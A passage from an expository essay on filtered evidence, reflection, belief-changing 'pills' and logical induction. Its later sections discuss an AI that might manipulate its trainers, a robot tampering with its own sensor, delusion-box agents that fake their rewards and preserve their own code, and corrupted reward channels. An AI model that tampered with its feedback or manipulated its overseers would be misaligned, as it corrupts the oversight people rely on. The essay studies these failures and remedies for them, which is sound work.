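The warder has no stake in what A believes, but many sources do. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He has to tell the truth but can leave out some of what he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The Alignment Forum's *Filtered evidence* uses the term for evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

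Suppose there are ten independent signs like the stamp, and each is present with probability .6 if the box holds a diamond and .4 if it is empty. The arguer mentions three. Taken at face value, they favour a diamond by about 3.4 to 1. But if he had time for only three, and would have mentioned three whenever at least three were present, the buyer has learned only that at least three are present, which favours a diamond by about 1.2 to 1. If he would have mentioned every sign he found, the other seven are missing, and the evidence favours an empty box by about 5 to 1.

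Even if the buyer is certain of every word he said, she can't know which of these ratios to use without a view about why he said it. If he said it to set up a later claim, she may also need a view about everything he will go on to say.

More evidence doesn't always solve the problem. Bird and Frug (2025), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, study a source that must disclose true evidence for ever but has a little choice about which. In one application, a firm knows whether its finances are sound or weak. Each period it privately sees two independent indicators and must publish exactly one of them, unaltered. Each indicator has the same probability of being right, its accuracy. By favouring one kind of indicator when it has both, the firm can vary how often it publishes good news, within limits:

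| | Accuracy 4/5 | Accuracy 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound firm publishes good news | 64% to 96% of the time | 36% to 84% of the time |
| Weak firm publishes good news | 4% to 36% of the time | 16% to 64% of the time |

At an accuracy of 4/5 the ranges don't overlap, so a rating agency that counts the reports will eventually learn the truth whatever the firm does. At 3/5 they do overlap. Both kinds of firm could publish good news half the time, and if they did, the agency would learn nothing from even a million reports. The ranges begin to overlap when accuracy falls below about .71.

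If firms published good news whenever they could, an alert agency would eventually learn which were sound. With indicators that are right 3/5 of the time, a weak firm would publish good news 64% of the time and a sound firm 84%. Only an agency that mistook the reports for random samples would become convinced that the weak firm was sound. To stop an alert agency from learning, a sound firm has to hold back some of its good news. If each firm is to publish good news half the time, a sound firm with one good and one bad indicator must publish the good one only 29% of the time, and a weak firm in the same position must publish it 71% of the time.

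A sound firm might go along with this once it has the rating it wants. Suppose the agency is .45 confident that the firm is sound and approves it once that confidence reaches .5. Until then, both sound and weak firms publish good news whenever they can. One favourable report raises the agency's confidence to .52. Both kinds of firm then switch to uninformative reports, so the agency's confidence never changes again. A weak firm has a 64% chance of winning permanent approval with its first report. Bird and Frug show that neither kind of firm has a reason to depart from this plan, and that the agency updates correctly.

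The source doesn't have to know the truth at the start. In another of their examples, a bureaucrat wants to prevent a reform, and a politician will enact one only if she becomes 95% confident about what is needed. Both begin with no idea. The bureaucrat receives two signals each period, each with an accuracy of 3/5, and for seven periods he discloses one of the two at random. Even if all seven disclosed signals agree, she will be only about 94.5% confident. By then he has seen twice as many signals as she has, and Bird and Frug show that this is enough for him to block her learning from then on.

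A change in how the source selects reports would help the agency and the politician. For example, if an auditor tossed a coin each period to decide which of the firm's two indicators to publish, a sound firm would publish good news 60% of the time and a weak one 40%, and the agency would eventually learn whether the firm was sound or weak. Treating the reports as uncertain evidence wouldn't help, since the agency and the politician know exactly what each report says.

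## A pill that changes beliefs: which changes count as learning?

The rating agency updated correctly on reports that the firm had chosen. But someone can also change a person's credences without showing her anything, such as by slipping a drug into her coffee. Dogmatic probabilists can easily explain why this isn't learning, since the drugged person hasn't conditioned on anything she observed. Radical probabilists accept that credences can rationally shift without the person becoming certain of anything, so they need another way to tell learning from interference.

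### A signal and a pill

A bet on a proposition A costs .6 and pays 1 if A is true. An agent whose credence in A is .5 expects to lose .1 on it, so she declines.

Suppose she can first wait for a soft signal, such as a glimpse in poor light, that will move her credence in A to either .9 or .1. She thinks these equally likely, and she trusts the signal, meaning that her current probability for A, conditional on ending up at .9, is .9. At .9 she would take the bet, which would then be worth .3, and at .1 she would decline it. Waiting is therefore worth .5 × .3 = .15.

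She could instead swallow a pill that always moves her credence to .9. She would then take the bet and expect to gain .3. But the pill works the same way whether or not A is true, so by her current credence she would be taking a bet worth −.1.

Now suppose there are two pills, one that moves her to .9 and one that moves her to .1, and she tosses a coin to choose between them.

| What she does first | Later credence in A | Does she bet? | Value by her present lights |
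|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .5 | No | 0 |
| Waits for the signal | .9 or .1 | Only at .9 | +.15 |
| Takes the first pill | .9 | Yes | −.10 |
| Tosses a coin for a pill | .9 or .1 | Only at .9 | −.05 |

The signal and the coin toss lead to the same credences equally often, and to the same choices. They differ in value because she now thinks that A would be true 90% of the time if the signal raised her credence in A to .9, but only half the time if a pill did.

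### Reflection and the martingale condition

Bas van Fraassen, who devised the Judy Benjamin example, proposed a principle about such conditional probabilities in 1984. Let P stand for the agent's present credences and Q for the ones she will have at some later time. The reflection principle requires that

P(A | Q(A) = x) = x.

The shopkeeper needed this trust in her later self before she could condition on her new credences. The principle holds for the agent's view of the signal but not for her view of the pills.

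The martingale condition is weaker. Like Huttegger's test for hidden evidence, it requires her present credence to be a weighted average of those she might come to have, but it also fixes the weights:

P(A) = P(Q₁)Q₁(A) + … + P(Qₙ)Qₙ(A),

where P(Qᵢ) is her probability of ending up with the credences Qᵢ. The signal passes, since the average of .9 and .1 is .5. The first pill fails. But the coin-toss pills pass, so the condition can't distinguish them from the signal if we apply it only to A.

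The coin-toss pills violate the martingale condition when we apply it to "A is true and I end up at .9". The agent's present credence in this is .5 × .5, or .25. If she will know her own credences, her later credence in it will be .9 if she ends up at .9 and 0 if she ends up at .1, so the average is .45. More generally, Huttegger proves that an agent who satisfies the martingale condition for every proposition, including those about her own later credences, also satisfies reflection if she will be certain what those credences are.

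### Betting against a later self

The usual argument for the martingale condition is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose an agent's credence in A is .5, but she thinks there is a .8 chance that it will rise to .9 and a .2 chance that it will fall to .1. She therefore expects an average of .74. The bookmaker makes two trades with her today, both at prices she considers fair:

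- He pays her $50 for a ticket that will pay him $100 if A is true.
- She pays him $74 for a ticket that will pay her $100 multiplied by her later credence in A.

Later, her ticket pays either $90 or $10, and she now considers that amount a fair price for buying back the ticket she sold. She buys it back from the bookmaker, the two payments cancel, and she has lost $24. If the average had been lower than her present credence, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades.

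Someone who plans to toss a coin for a pill is safe from this scheme, but not from one that uses conditional bets. The bookmaker buys a $100 ticket on A from her for $50, and the sale is void unless she ends up at .9. If she does, he sells the ticket back to her for $90. He also sells her, for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if she ends up at .9. She loses $30 if she gets the first pill and $10 if she gets the second.

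In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms credits arguments of this kind to Michael Goldstein and van Fraassen. He adds that reflection is sufficient as well as necessary for safety from a Dutch book, provided that the agent has finitely many possible later credences, will know which she has, and faces a bookmaker who knows no more than she does. In that case, the bookmaker can achieve nothing by betting with her today and tomorrow that he couldn't achieve with conditional bets she would accept today. If her credences obey the probability axioms, nobody can make a Dutch book against her from bets placed at a single time.

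### Drugs, sirens and forgotten dinners

In 1991, David Christensen objected to reflection with an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who learns she has just taken it may be sure that in an hour she will be .99 confident that she can fly. Reflection would require her to be .99 confident now that she can fly.

Forgetting causes the same problem without any drug. In William Talbott's example, a person knows that he had spaghetti for dinner and that in a year he will have no idea whether he did. He shouldn't lower his credence now to match his future one. Skyrms uses the story of Ulysses, who believes that the sirens' song will make him stop thinking the rocks are dangerous. Ulysses's probability that the rocks are dangerous, conditional on his soon assigning this a probability below .1, is still much higher than .1. He therefore arranges not to hear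 the song, and to be unable to steer the ship if he does.

A bookmaker could take money from all these people. Christensen replied that such a loss needn't show irrationality. If a husband and wife disagree about a horse's chances, someone who bets with both of them can guarantee a profit, even though each opinion may be reasonable. The woman who has taken LSQ disagrees with her later self in much the same way. She could make her credences agree by believing now that she can fly, but it would be far more sensible to give her wallet to a friend so that she can't bet later.

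Van Fraassen defended reflection by comparing expressing a credence to making a promise, which nobody can sincerely do while expecting not to stand by it. This comparison seems weakest in these cases, because the drug, and not the woman herself, will have produced her later opinion.

According to Huttegger, most philosophers now agree that reflection isn't a general requirement of rationality, and many restrict it to cases where the agent gains information. That restriction would be circular without a separate account of what gaining information is. Skyrms avoids the circularity by treating reflection as a description of the agent's attitude. An agent who satisfies reflection for a coming change in her credences regards that change as learning. Ulysses violates it, so he regards the song as interference.

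### Good's theorem

One reason to care whether an agent has this attitude comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent who will condition on it.

Suppose she has to choose an act a, whose value U(a, s) depends on the state of the world s. She can choose now, or she can first see the result e of a free experiment. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is

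max over a of: Σₑ Σₛ P(s)P(e|s)U(a, s).

If she waits, she can expect

Σₑ of: max over a of Σₛ P(s)P(e|s)U(a, s).

The two formulas contain the same terms, but in the first she picks one act for all the results, and in the second she picks the best act for each result. Waiting can't be worse, because she could still choose the same act whatever the result. Waiting is strictly better unless one act is best after every result that might occur.

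Skyrms explains that the proof assumes the experiment will not spoil the acts it is meant to inform. An Abbott and Costello film shows how this can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is, which leaves it useless when he needs it. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to respond properly to the result. In Skyrms's example, a prisoner has good reason to refuse free information because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever he observes.

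The proof also depends on how the agent values acts, and it fails in Jeffrey's own decision theory. There, an agent values an act by how well he would expect things to go if he learned that he would perform it. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that he would also take a second box containing $1,000. Before he chooses, she offers him a free look into the closed box, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who accept. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, so accepting the offer is evidence that the closed box is empty. A follower of Jeffrey's theory would therefore decline. Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory, where the agent considers only what his act would bring about.

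### From certain results to soft signals

Good assumed that the agent becomes certain of an experimental result. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extended Good's theorem to agents who update by Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms's version of the argument relies on his proposal that an agent who satisfies reflection can condition on her own new credences. Good's proof then works with "my credence in A is now .9" in place of an experimental result.

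Skyrms also shows that the theorem doesn't require Jeffrey's rule. Let V(p) be the value of the best act available to an agent whose credence in A is p. For the bet at the start of this section, V(p) is the larger of 0 and p − .6. Its graph is flat up to .6 and then rises, so a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Such a function is convex, which means that its average over several values of p is never less than its value at their average. For the signal, V is .3 at credence .9 and 0 at credence .1, an average of .15, while V at the average credence of .5 is 0.

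So far the proof uses only the martingale condition, so it also holds for the coin-toss pills. The last step needs reflection: the value the agent will place on her choice when she has a certain later credence must equal the value she places on that choice now, conditional on her coming to have that credence. With the coin-toss pills, these values differ. After the first pill she would think the bet worth .3, but now she thinks that taking it then would be worth −.1. That is why waiting for the signal has an expected value of .15, while tossing the coin has an expected value of −.05.

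Frank Ramsey worked out part of this theorem in the 1920s. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages in which Ramsey considered learning whether some proposition k is true, where k matters only because it changes the probability of another proposition a. Ramsey saw that learning whether k is true must have a positive expected value unless k is irrelevant to a.

A shift can be useful in a particular decision without satisfying reflection. If the agent thought that A would be true only 80% of the time when the signal moved her probability for A to .9, waiting would still be worth .5 × (.8 − .6), or .1. But if the bet cost .85 instead of .6, she would still take it at .9, and so she would expect to lose .025 by waiting. If her shift satisfies reflection, she doesn't expect to lose by waiting, whatever the bet costs. Huttegger reports that reflection is, in a certain sense, equivalent to three things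 one might want from learning when nobody can say what the agent learned: she expects to become more accurate, she expects to make better decisions, and a bookmaker can't exploit her over time.

### What reflection can't supply

An agent can use reflection to say which shifts she would trust, but not to work out how to respond to an experience. A glimpse that moves one observer from .5 to either .9 or .1 might move another to either .7 or .3, and both could satisfy the principle. To apply the principle, each needs an opinion about how often A is true when she ends up with a given credence. The shopkeeper could get such an opinion from a record of past glimpses, and someone considering a pill could get it from a pharmacologist. Neither could get this knowledge of the process from reflection itself.

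Her opinion can also be wrong. Suppose she believes that a benevolent oracle will give her the first pill only when A is very probably true. She may then satisfy reflection and regard taking the pill as learning, even if the supposed oracle chooses pills by tossing a coin. Conversely, a person who distrusts a reliable instrument will treat its effects on her beliefs as interference.

The principle does exclude any pill whose effect she fully foresees ("If you know where you're going, you're already there," as Skyrms puts it), unless the pill leaves her credence unchanged.

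She also has to apply the test before the change, because once the pill has raised her credence to .9, she will consider the bet a good one. If she remembers taking the pill, she can discount her confidence and return to .5, as the shopkeeper did after hearing about the deceptive lamp. So the pill is dangerous only if it also makes her forget taking it or stops her from realizing that she should discount her confidence.

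### Changing one's mind by thinking

People also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. A mathematician who picks a number near 10²⁰⁰ at random might start with a credence of about 1 in 460 that it is prime, because primes are about that common there. She then works through a quick test that few composite numbers pass, finds that her number passes, and becomes nearly certain that it is prime.

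The probability axioms don't allow for this. Whether the number is prime follows from the laws of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent agent who accepted those laws would have had a credence of 0 or 1 from the start.

Skyrms also applies reflection to deliberation. If an agent thinks that further thought may change her mind, she shouldn't be certain now. She also can't regard thinking as learning if she has designed it to reach a conclusion she wants. If thinking is free and she satisfies reflection, the theorem about free information applies to thinking too. But Skyrms doesn't explain how she should set her credences before she finishes thinking.

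Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a detailed answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. Prices are influenced by a deductive process, such as a theorem prover, which adds newly proved sentences to a list each day, and by an infinite collection of traders. Traders are simple programs that use past prices and the list to place orders that depend continuously on the current price.

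Suppose only two traders are interested in a sentence whose price is p. One orders 30 × (.9 − p) shares and the other orders 10 × (.5 − p), where a negative order is an offer to sell. At a price of .8, the first buys three shares and the second sells three. The orders cancel, so the market loses nothing whether the sentence is true or false. If traders still want to buy at $1, the market can safely sell to them, since a share never pays more than that. The real calculation sets prices for many sentences at once and gets close enough to this balance. Each trader has a limited budget, so one that keeps losing runs out of influence. The budgets shrink down the list of traders so that their total is finite.

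A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains don't. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that no trader in the collection can exploit the market, and most of the method's good properties follow from this. For example, if sentences priced at .80 kept turning out true 90% of the time, a trader could make money forever by buying them, so the prices must eventually become calibrated. Each price must also eventually settle down, because a trader could exploit endless swings just as a bookmaker could. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that a definite procedure can have all these properties.

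The price of an unproved sentence can move because a trader has found a pattern, even if no proof bears directly on that sentence. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, the method explains where such shifts come from. But it assumes that the deductive process is reliable. If somebody added false sentences to the list, the market would reward traders for betting on them.

### Trust in a process

Reasoners of this kind, called logical inductors, also come to trust their own future prices, though not quite in van Fraassen's sense. The self-referential sentence "Tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below .5" shows why. If tomorrow's price is .4, the sentence is true, so its price conditional on that supposition should be 1, but reflection requires .4. Logical inductors satisfy a weaker version of reflection, which avoids the paradox by not conditioning on exact prices.

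Logical inductors trust the result of a calculation. Like a sum, the algorithm has a definite output for every day, whether or not anyone runs it. A computer meant to run it may output something else if a cosmic ray flips a bit or someone alters its memory. Demski, who works on the theory of such reasoners, stresses that a logical inductor has no similar reason to trust the beliefs its hardware actually produces tomorrow.

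He uses the same distinction to explain why a radical probabilist would refuse a pill that altered her beliefs arbitrarily. She is willing to accept the next result of a thought process she trusts, but the pill would interrupt that process. Even switching to another rational process could interrupt it. Two logical inductors needn't trust each other on questions that no proof will ever settle, however long either has been thinking. So an agent who followed one for three days and then switched to the other might end up with credences she couldn't have trusted in advance.

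### A reasoner misled by true theorems

A reasoner who conditions on proofs one at a time can be much easier to manipulate. Demski proved this for any reasoner who has credences a computer could calculate, respects elementary logic, and conditions on each theorem she is shown. The manipulator shows her only genuine theorems but chooses which ones and in what order.

Let X be a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, and suppose her credence in it is .5. The manipulator finds a sentence Y that is provable from X, although her credence in Y given X is only .5. He shows her a proof of "if X, then Y". This excludes the possibility that X is true and Y false, which had probability .25, so her credence in X falls to .25/.75, or 1/3. A second theorem of the same kind lowers it to 1/5. He can then raise it with theorems of the form "if not-X, then Z", which take it back to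 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 2/3, and he can keep lowering and raising it in this way forever.

He will never run out of suitable theorems. If she gave every sentence provable from X a probability above .5 given X, a computer could use her credences to separate all the sentences X proves from all those it refutes. Logicians have shown that no program can do this.

The reasoner is certain only of truths, and she makes no mistake in conditioning on them. She may even satisfy reflection, if she thinks of each theorem as the answer to a question that would have arisen anyway. Her mistake, like A's with the warder, is to ignore how someone chose what to tell her.

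Demski's colleague Sam Eisenstat found a remedy that makes this selection part of what she learns. His reasoner assumes that nature draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution, discarding any that contradict the earlier ones by elementary logic. When she sees a theorem, she conditions on its having been the next sentence drawn, not just on its being true. Suppose X and not-X each have a .01 chance of being drawn each time. As long as neither contradicts the sentences she has already seen, each has at least a .01 chance of coming next, so her credence in X stays between .01 and .99. Her expectations depend only on which sentences remain possible, and each theorem can only reduce that set, so her credences eventually settle whatever order the theorems arrive in.

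The assumption is false when a manipulator chooses the theorems, but it still protects her from endless manipulation. She may settle on a poor credence, though, so it gives her less than she would want from a model of her source. Demski thinks the remedy produces a rather stupid reasoner, and he suspects that any similar remedy will have the same fault or be impossible to compute. Logical inductors avoid endless manipulation in another way, because a trader could profit from every swing in their prices. Someone who controls the order of the proofs might still be able to move those prices for a while.

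### Which future opinions deserve trust?

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) applies these ideas to people and AI systems. In his terminology, one agent endorses another's beliefs if her probability for a claim, given that the other agent's probability is x, is also x. Reflection is complete endorsement of one's own future beliefs. Logical inductors satisfy a weaker version of reflection, but Demski considers even that unrealistic for people. He wouldn't defer to himself a year from now about what he ate for lunch yesterday, and he notes that a contract may be unenforceable if someone signed it while drunk.

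He then imagines an AI system that endorses all its future beliefs, including those it will have after people retrain it. On Tuesday it predicts that on Wednesday its trainers will teach it that it should have shut down on Tuesday, so it shuts down at once. This seems useful, because its overseers can influence its behaviour with conclusions they haven't reached yet. But the same system might manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, and it would endorse the resulting belief because it has no way to regard any feedback as interference.

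Demski proposes that the system endorse future beliefs selectively, according to how legitimate it estimates they will be. He uses "legitimacy" to mean whatever actually makes reasoning good, rather than what an agent currently endorses. Beliefs that came from deceiving the trainers or seizing control of the feedback would not count as legitimate. He also warns against building a system that maximises people's endorsement, because it would probably find a flaw in their judgement and exploit it.

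To handle the case of the pill, an agent needs a view about which ways of forming beliefs are sound, and it should apply reflection only to beliefs formed in those ways. But Demski doesn't offer a rule for estimating legitimacy. He lists dozens of features that might contribute to it, such as valid logic, plausible assumptions, independent arguments for the same conclusion and the absence of a motive to reach it. He suspects that no simple theory covers them all, so people and AI systems would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together.

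That would work only if a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy tended to correct its errors rather than compound them. Demski hopes to find an argument for this, but he admits that a system that recognised many forms of manipulation and missed a few could still cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the essay objected that people disagree about what makes reasoning legitimate. Two systems that began with slightly different ideas of legitimacy might each improve by its own standards and end up disagreeing about which of them had been misled.

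## A robot that can adjust its own sensor

Demski's imagined AI system could corrupt its own feedback by manipulating the people who trained it. A cleaning robot can do the same by adjusting its dirt sensor, and its case is simple enough that we can calculate what it should believe.

### Four kinds of influence

Suppose the robot wants to know whether a room is clean. It can influence its eventual opinion in four ways.

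| Influence | Example | Is it ordinary inquiry? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to observe | Pointing the sensor under the bed | Yes |
| Changing the thing observed | Mopping the floor and checking the result | Yes, if the robot allows for the effect of mopping |
| Changing the sensor | Wiping the lens, or fixing the light at green | Wiping the lens is, but fixing the light isn't |
| Changing the resulting belief | Thinking for longer, or overwriting a number in memory | Thinking is, but overwriting isn't |

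A robot can still mislead itself by choosing where to look. If it checks only the doorway, it may learn little about the rest of the room, just as an employer learns little from letters whose writers the applicant chose. Changing the thing observed is often part of an experiment, as when the student had to drop a ball to time its fall. Changes to the sensor or the belief can be good or bad, so knowing which part the robot changed isn't enough to judge the change.

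The martingale condition gives a better test if we apply it to each act separately. For an act a that might lead to readings r₁, …, rₙ, it requires

P(clean | a) = P(r₁ | a)Q₁(clean) + … + P(rₙ | a)Qₙ(clean),

where Qᵢ is what the robot would believe after doing a and getting the reading rᵢ.

Suppose mopping leaves the room clean with probability .95. After mopping, the robot's credence that the room is clean should average .95, which may be much higher than before. The robot isn't deceiving itself, because mopping also raises the left side of the equation. Fixing the light at green doesn't, so if the robot's credence still rises on average, the robot has deceived itself.

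The condition applies to an act together with the robot's way of updating. A robot that fixes the light at green and then ignores it meets the condition, because it has only thrown away some information.

### What a green light is worth

In this invented example, the robot gives probability .5 to the room being clean before it checks its sensor. Normally, the sensor shows a green light with probability .9 if the room is clean and .1 if it is dirty, and otherwise shows red. If the robot flips a switch, the sensor always shows green.

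The robot might treat green as proof that the room is clean. It might instead use a fixed soft input, which means that it shifts to .9 for "clean" whenever it sees green and to .1 whenever it sees red. Or it might condition on the reading together with what it did to the sensor. With an honest sensor, this gives

(.9 × .5) / [(.9 × .5) + (.1 × .5)] = .9,

and with a tampered one it gives

(1 × .5) / [(1 × .5) + (1 × .5)] = .5.

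Suppose that after the tampered reading, a separate device that the switch doesn't affect gives a reading nine times as probable in a dirty room as in a clean one. The last column shows what the robot then believes.

| Response to green | Honest sensor | Tampered sensor | Tampered sensor, then a 9:1 reading against "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats green as "clean" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed soft input | .9 | .9 | .5 |
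| Conditions on the reading and the act | .9 | .5 | .1 |

One advantage of the soft input over treating green as proof is that the robot can still change its mind. But the second reading doesn't correct the original mistake, so the robot's odds are still nine times too high afterwards.

The fixed input also violates the martingale condition. With an unaltered sensor, the robot expects green half the time and red half the time, so its expected later credence is .5. With the switch on, it is certain to see green and raise its credence to .9. So the robot can foresee that flipping the switch will make it more confident that the room is clean, even though this has no effect on the room.

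A fixed likelihood ratio of 9:1 would make matters worse if the light stayed on, as with Garber's repeated glimpses, because three green readings would raise the robot's probability for green to .999.

The robot may also be unsure whether someone has flipped the switch. Suppose it assigns unnoticed tampering a probability of .2, whether the room is clean or dirty. Green then has probability (.8 × .9) + (.2 × 1) = .92 if the room is clean and (.8 × .1) + (.2 × 1) = .28 if it is dirty, so the robot's credence in "clean" should be .92/(.92 + .28), or .77.

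A long run of green readings should eventually make this robot less confident that the room is clean. If the unaltered sensor's errors are independent and nothing in the room changes, the probability that the room is clean rises to about .80 after two green readings, but falls to .71 after ten and .60 after twenty. An unaltered sensor in a clean room would show red about once in ten readings, so an unbroken run of green suggests that someone has flipped the switch. A fixed soft input cannot represent this suspicion.

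### Letting the input depend on the act

A defender of Jeffrey's rule can fairly object that the rule doesn't require the same input every time. The robot could shift to .9 after an untampered green reading and to .5 after a tampered one. Both shifts satisfy rigidity for anything that depends only on the state of the room, so Jeffrey's rule would correctly update, for example, the robot's credence that the next guest will complain.

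But the .9 and the .5 came from the probabilities of green in a clean room and a dirty one, with the switch off and with it on. A robot that started at .8 instead of .5 would have to calculate different inputs from the same probabilities, .97 for an untampered reading and .8 for a tampered one.

Bayes factors would save the robot from recalculating when its prior changed. It could use 9 for an honest green reading and 1 for a tampered one. These factors restate the sensor model, since they are the probability of green in a clean room divided by its probability in a dirty one, .9/.1 and 1/1. A third setting could make the sensor show green half the time regardless of the room and work normally otherwise. The robot would then need to work out that green has probability .95 in a clean room and .55 in a dirty one, a factor of about 1.7.

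The robot could also learn its inputs from a record of how often rooms turned out to be clean after each combination of setting and reading. That would be a good method, but it would still estimate what a reading means under each act.

### When tampering pays

Whether the robot has a reason to flip the switch depends on both what it values and how it updates. Suppose for now that it can't clean the room.

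| What the robot values | Expected value with an honest sensor | Expected value after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| A green light | .5 | 1 |
| High credence in "clean", using the fixed soft input | .5 | .9 |
| High credence in "clean", conditioning on the reading and the act | .5 | .5 |
| A clean room | .5 | .5 |

Correct updating removes the motive to adjust the sensor only for a robot that values its own confidence. A robot that wants the light to be green will flip the switch even if it knows that the light no longer means anything.

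A robot that wants a clean room has a reason not to tamper with its sensor if the reading can guide what it does next. Suppose a clean room is worth 1, and mopping costs .25 and leaves the room clean with probability .95, whatever its state before, so mopping is worth .70. If the robot doesn't tamper, it skips mopping after green, with an expected value of .90, and mops after red, with an expected value of .70, for an average of .80. If it tampers and updates correctly, the green light is uninformative, so it mops and expects only .70.

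With the fixed soft input, the robot would see green after tampering, become .9 confident that the room is clean, and leave it alone. The room would be clean only half the time, so the plan is worth .50 by the robot's present credences. But if the robot ranks plans by how good it *will think* the result is, it will score tampering at .90 and prefer it to observing without tampering, like someone who takes a pill because it will make a bet look attractive.

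### Agents with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined this motive in four kinds of artificial agent. They based the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the acts with the highest expected value. Everything each agent observes must pass through a "delusion box". At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with whatever the agent chooses.

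The reinforcement-learning agent, which values a reward signal between 0 and 1, programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. It may not be sure that it has such a box. If p is its probability that the box exists and r is the average reward it expects without using the box, then using the box is worth at least p, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). So it will use the box by the time

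p > 1/(2 − r).

If it expects an average reward of .5 from honest work, a probability of two-thirds is enough.

The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal quickly, but it recognises the goal only by its observations. The value of success halves with each additional step. If the box can produce the right observations in three steps and real success would take ten, the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions, so it programs the box to show something monotonous.

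Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. It values observations that rule out possible environments, and it can't learn about the world outside from a sequence it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent need not have any false beliefs. It knows what program it gave the box, and Ring and Orseau point out that it can replace the reward while letting all its other information through. A better rule for uncertain evidence wouldn't change its behaviour, because it isn't confused about the evidence. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to lose information about the world, because that information comes from the observations they want to change.

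The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is encouraging but limited. The argument is informal, applies to an ideal version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and shows only that this agent won't use the box consistently. The agent may also have no incentive to clean rooms.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent then has the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has fixed its reward at the maximum, the remaining danger is that something will change the program that keeps the reward there.

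*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy in which the agent values the state of the world as its model represents it, instead of its observations. The paper acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems anyway. That is true of many modeling errors, but the cleaning robot's fixed soft input is a subtler one. The robot could work well for years while its sensor worked properly, and the flaw in its model would matter only when it gained access to the switch.

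In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues (2017) distinguished the true reward of a situation from the reward an agent observes there. They found that traditional learning methods do badly when the two can differ, even if the agent tries to compensate. One remedy they studied was to give the agent richer data, so that it could check a suspicious reward against information from elsewhere. The cleaning robot's separate device can provide this check only because the switch doesn't affect it. They also found that choosing partly at random can limit the damage under some assumptions, because an agent that optimises less hard is less likely to reach the situations where the observed reward is most inflated.

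### Acting without knowing what one has done

So far, we have assumed that a robot conditioning on its act knows what the act was. But its arm may have missed the switch, or its log may be wrong. Jeffrey thought acts could be uncertain in much the same way as observations. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, performing an act usually means making a proposition true, but the chapter on probability kinematics adds a section on "probabilistic acts".

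Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, quotes Jeffrey on decisions that may change the probabilities of several possibilities without making any of them certain. If there are two possibilities and one is good, Jeffrey describes the agent as trying to bring about the good one. If her decision would make it nearly certain, she may believe that she can bring it about.

Suppose the robot tries to turn the switch off and thinks its attempts succeed 80% of the time. In Jeffrey's terms, its decision produces a shift to .8 for "honest" and .2 for "tampered". It then sees green. The right answer is .77, as before. Averaging the two earlier answers would wrongly give (.8 × .9) + (.2 × .5) = .82.

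The average is wrong because the green light is also evidence about the switch. The light is green with probability 1 if the switch is on and .5 if it is off, so seeing green raises the probability of tampering from .2 to 1/3. Averaging with the updated weights gives (2/3 × .9) + (1/3 × .5) = .77. The robot can't settle whether it tampered before interpreting the reading, because the reading is evidence about both the tampering and what the sensor measures.

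A log helps only if tampering doesn't affect it. If flipping the switch makes the robot record "switch off", it will find the same entry whether or not it tampered. The entry then has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so the robot must rely on what it already believed about its habits.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks there is something "deeply right" about Jeffrey's treatment of acts. He uses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle but couldn't describe them. Appealing instead to inner acts, like deciding or trying, doesn't remove the uncertainty. Schwarz asks why an agent who decides to turn left couldn't be unsure what she decided, or whether she made a decision at all.

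But Jeffrey's treatment leaves open which probability shifts an agent can choose. When a robot's decision module sends a command to its motors, the resulting probabilities depend on what the robot already believes about its motors and surroundings. Schwarz finds it hard to state a rule that derives the right shifts from an agent's available acts and her beliefs, so the input problem arises for acts too.

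His solution resembles his treatment of sensory signals. He gives the agent a bare option proposition for each decision she could make. These propositions don't describe the decision or its effects, so the robot can be certain which option it chose without being certain that its arm reached the switch. It still needs probabilities for what happens after each choice.

Rigidity is also harder to state for acts. If the robot's attempt to flip the switch affects its other beliefs only by changing the probability that the switch is on, the robot can use Jeffrey's rule to update those beliefs. But reaching for the switch might also smear the lens. Herrmann observes that Jeffrey didn't discuss this in *The Logic of Decision*, and that the obvious way to state the condition fails. An agent usually acts because she has learned something, and the fact that she has learned it may bear on other matters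 whatever she does. One repair Herrmann considers is to require rigidity only for propositions that aren't about the agent's own state of knowledge.

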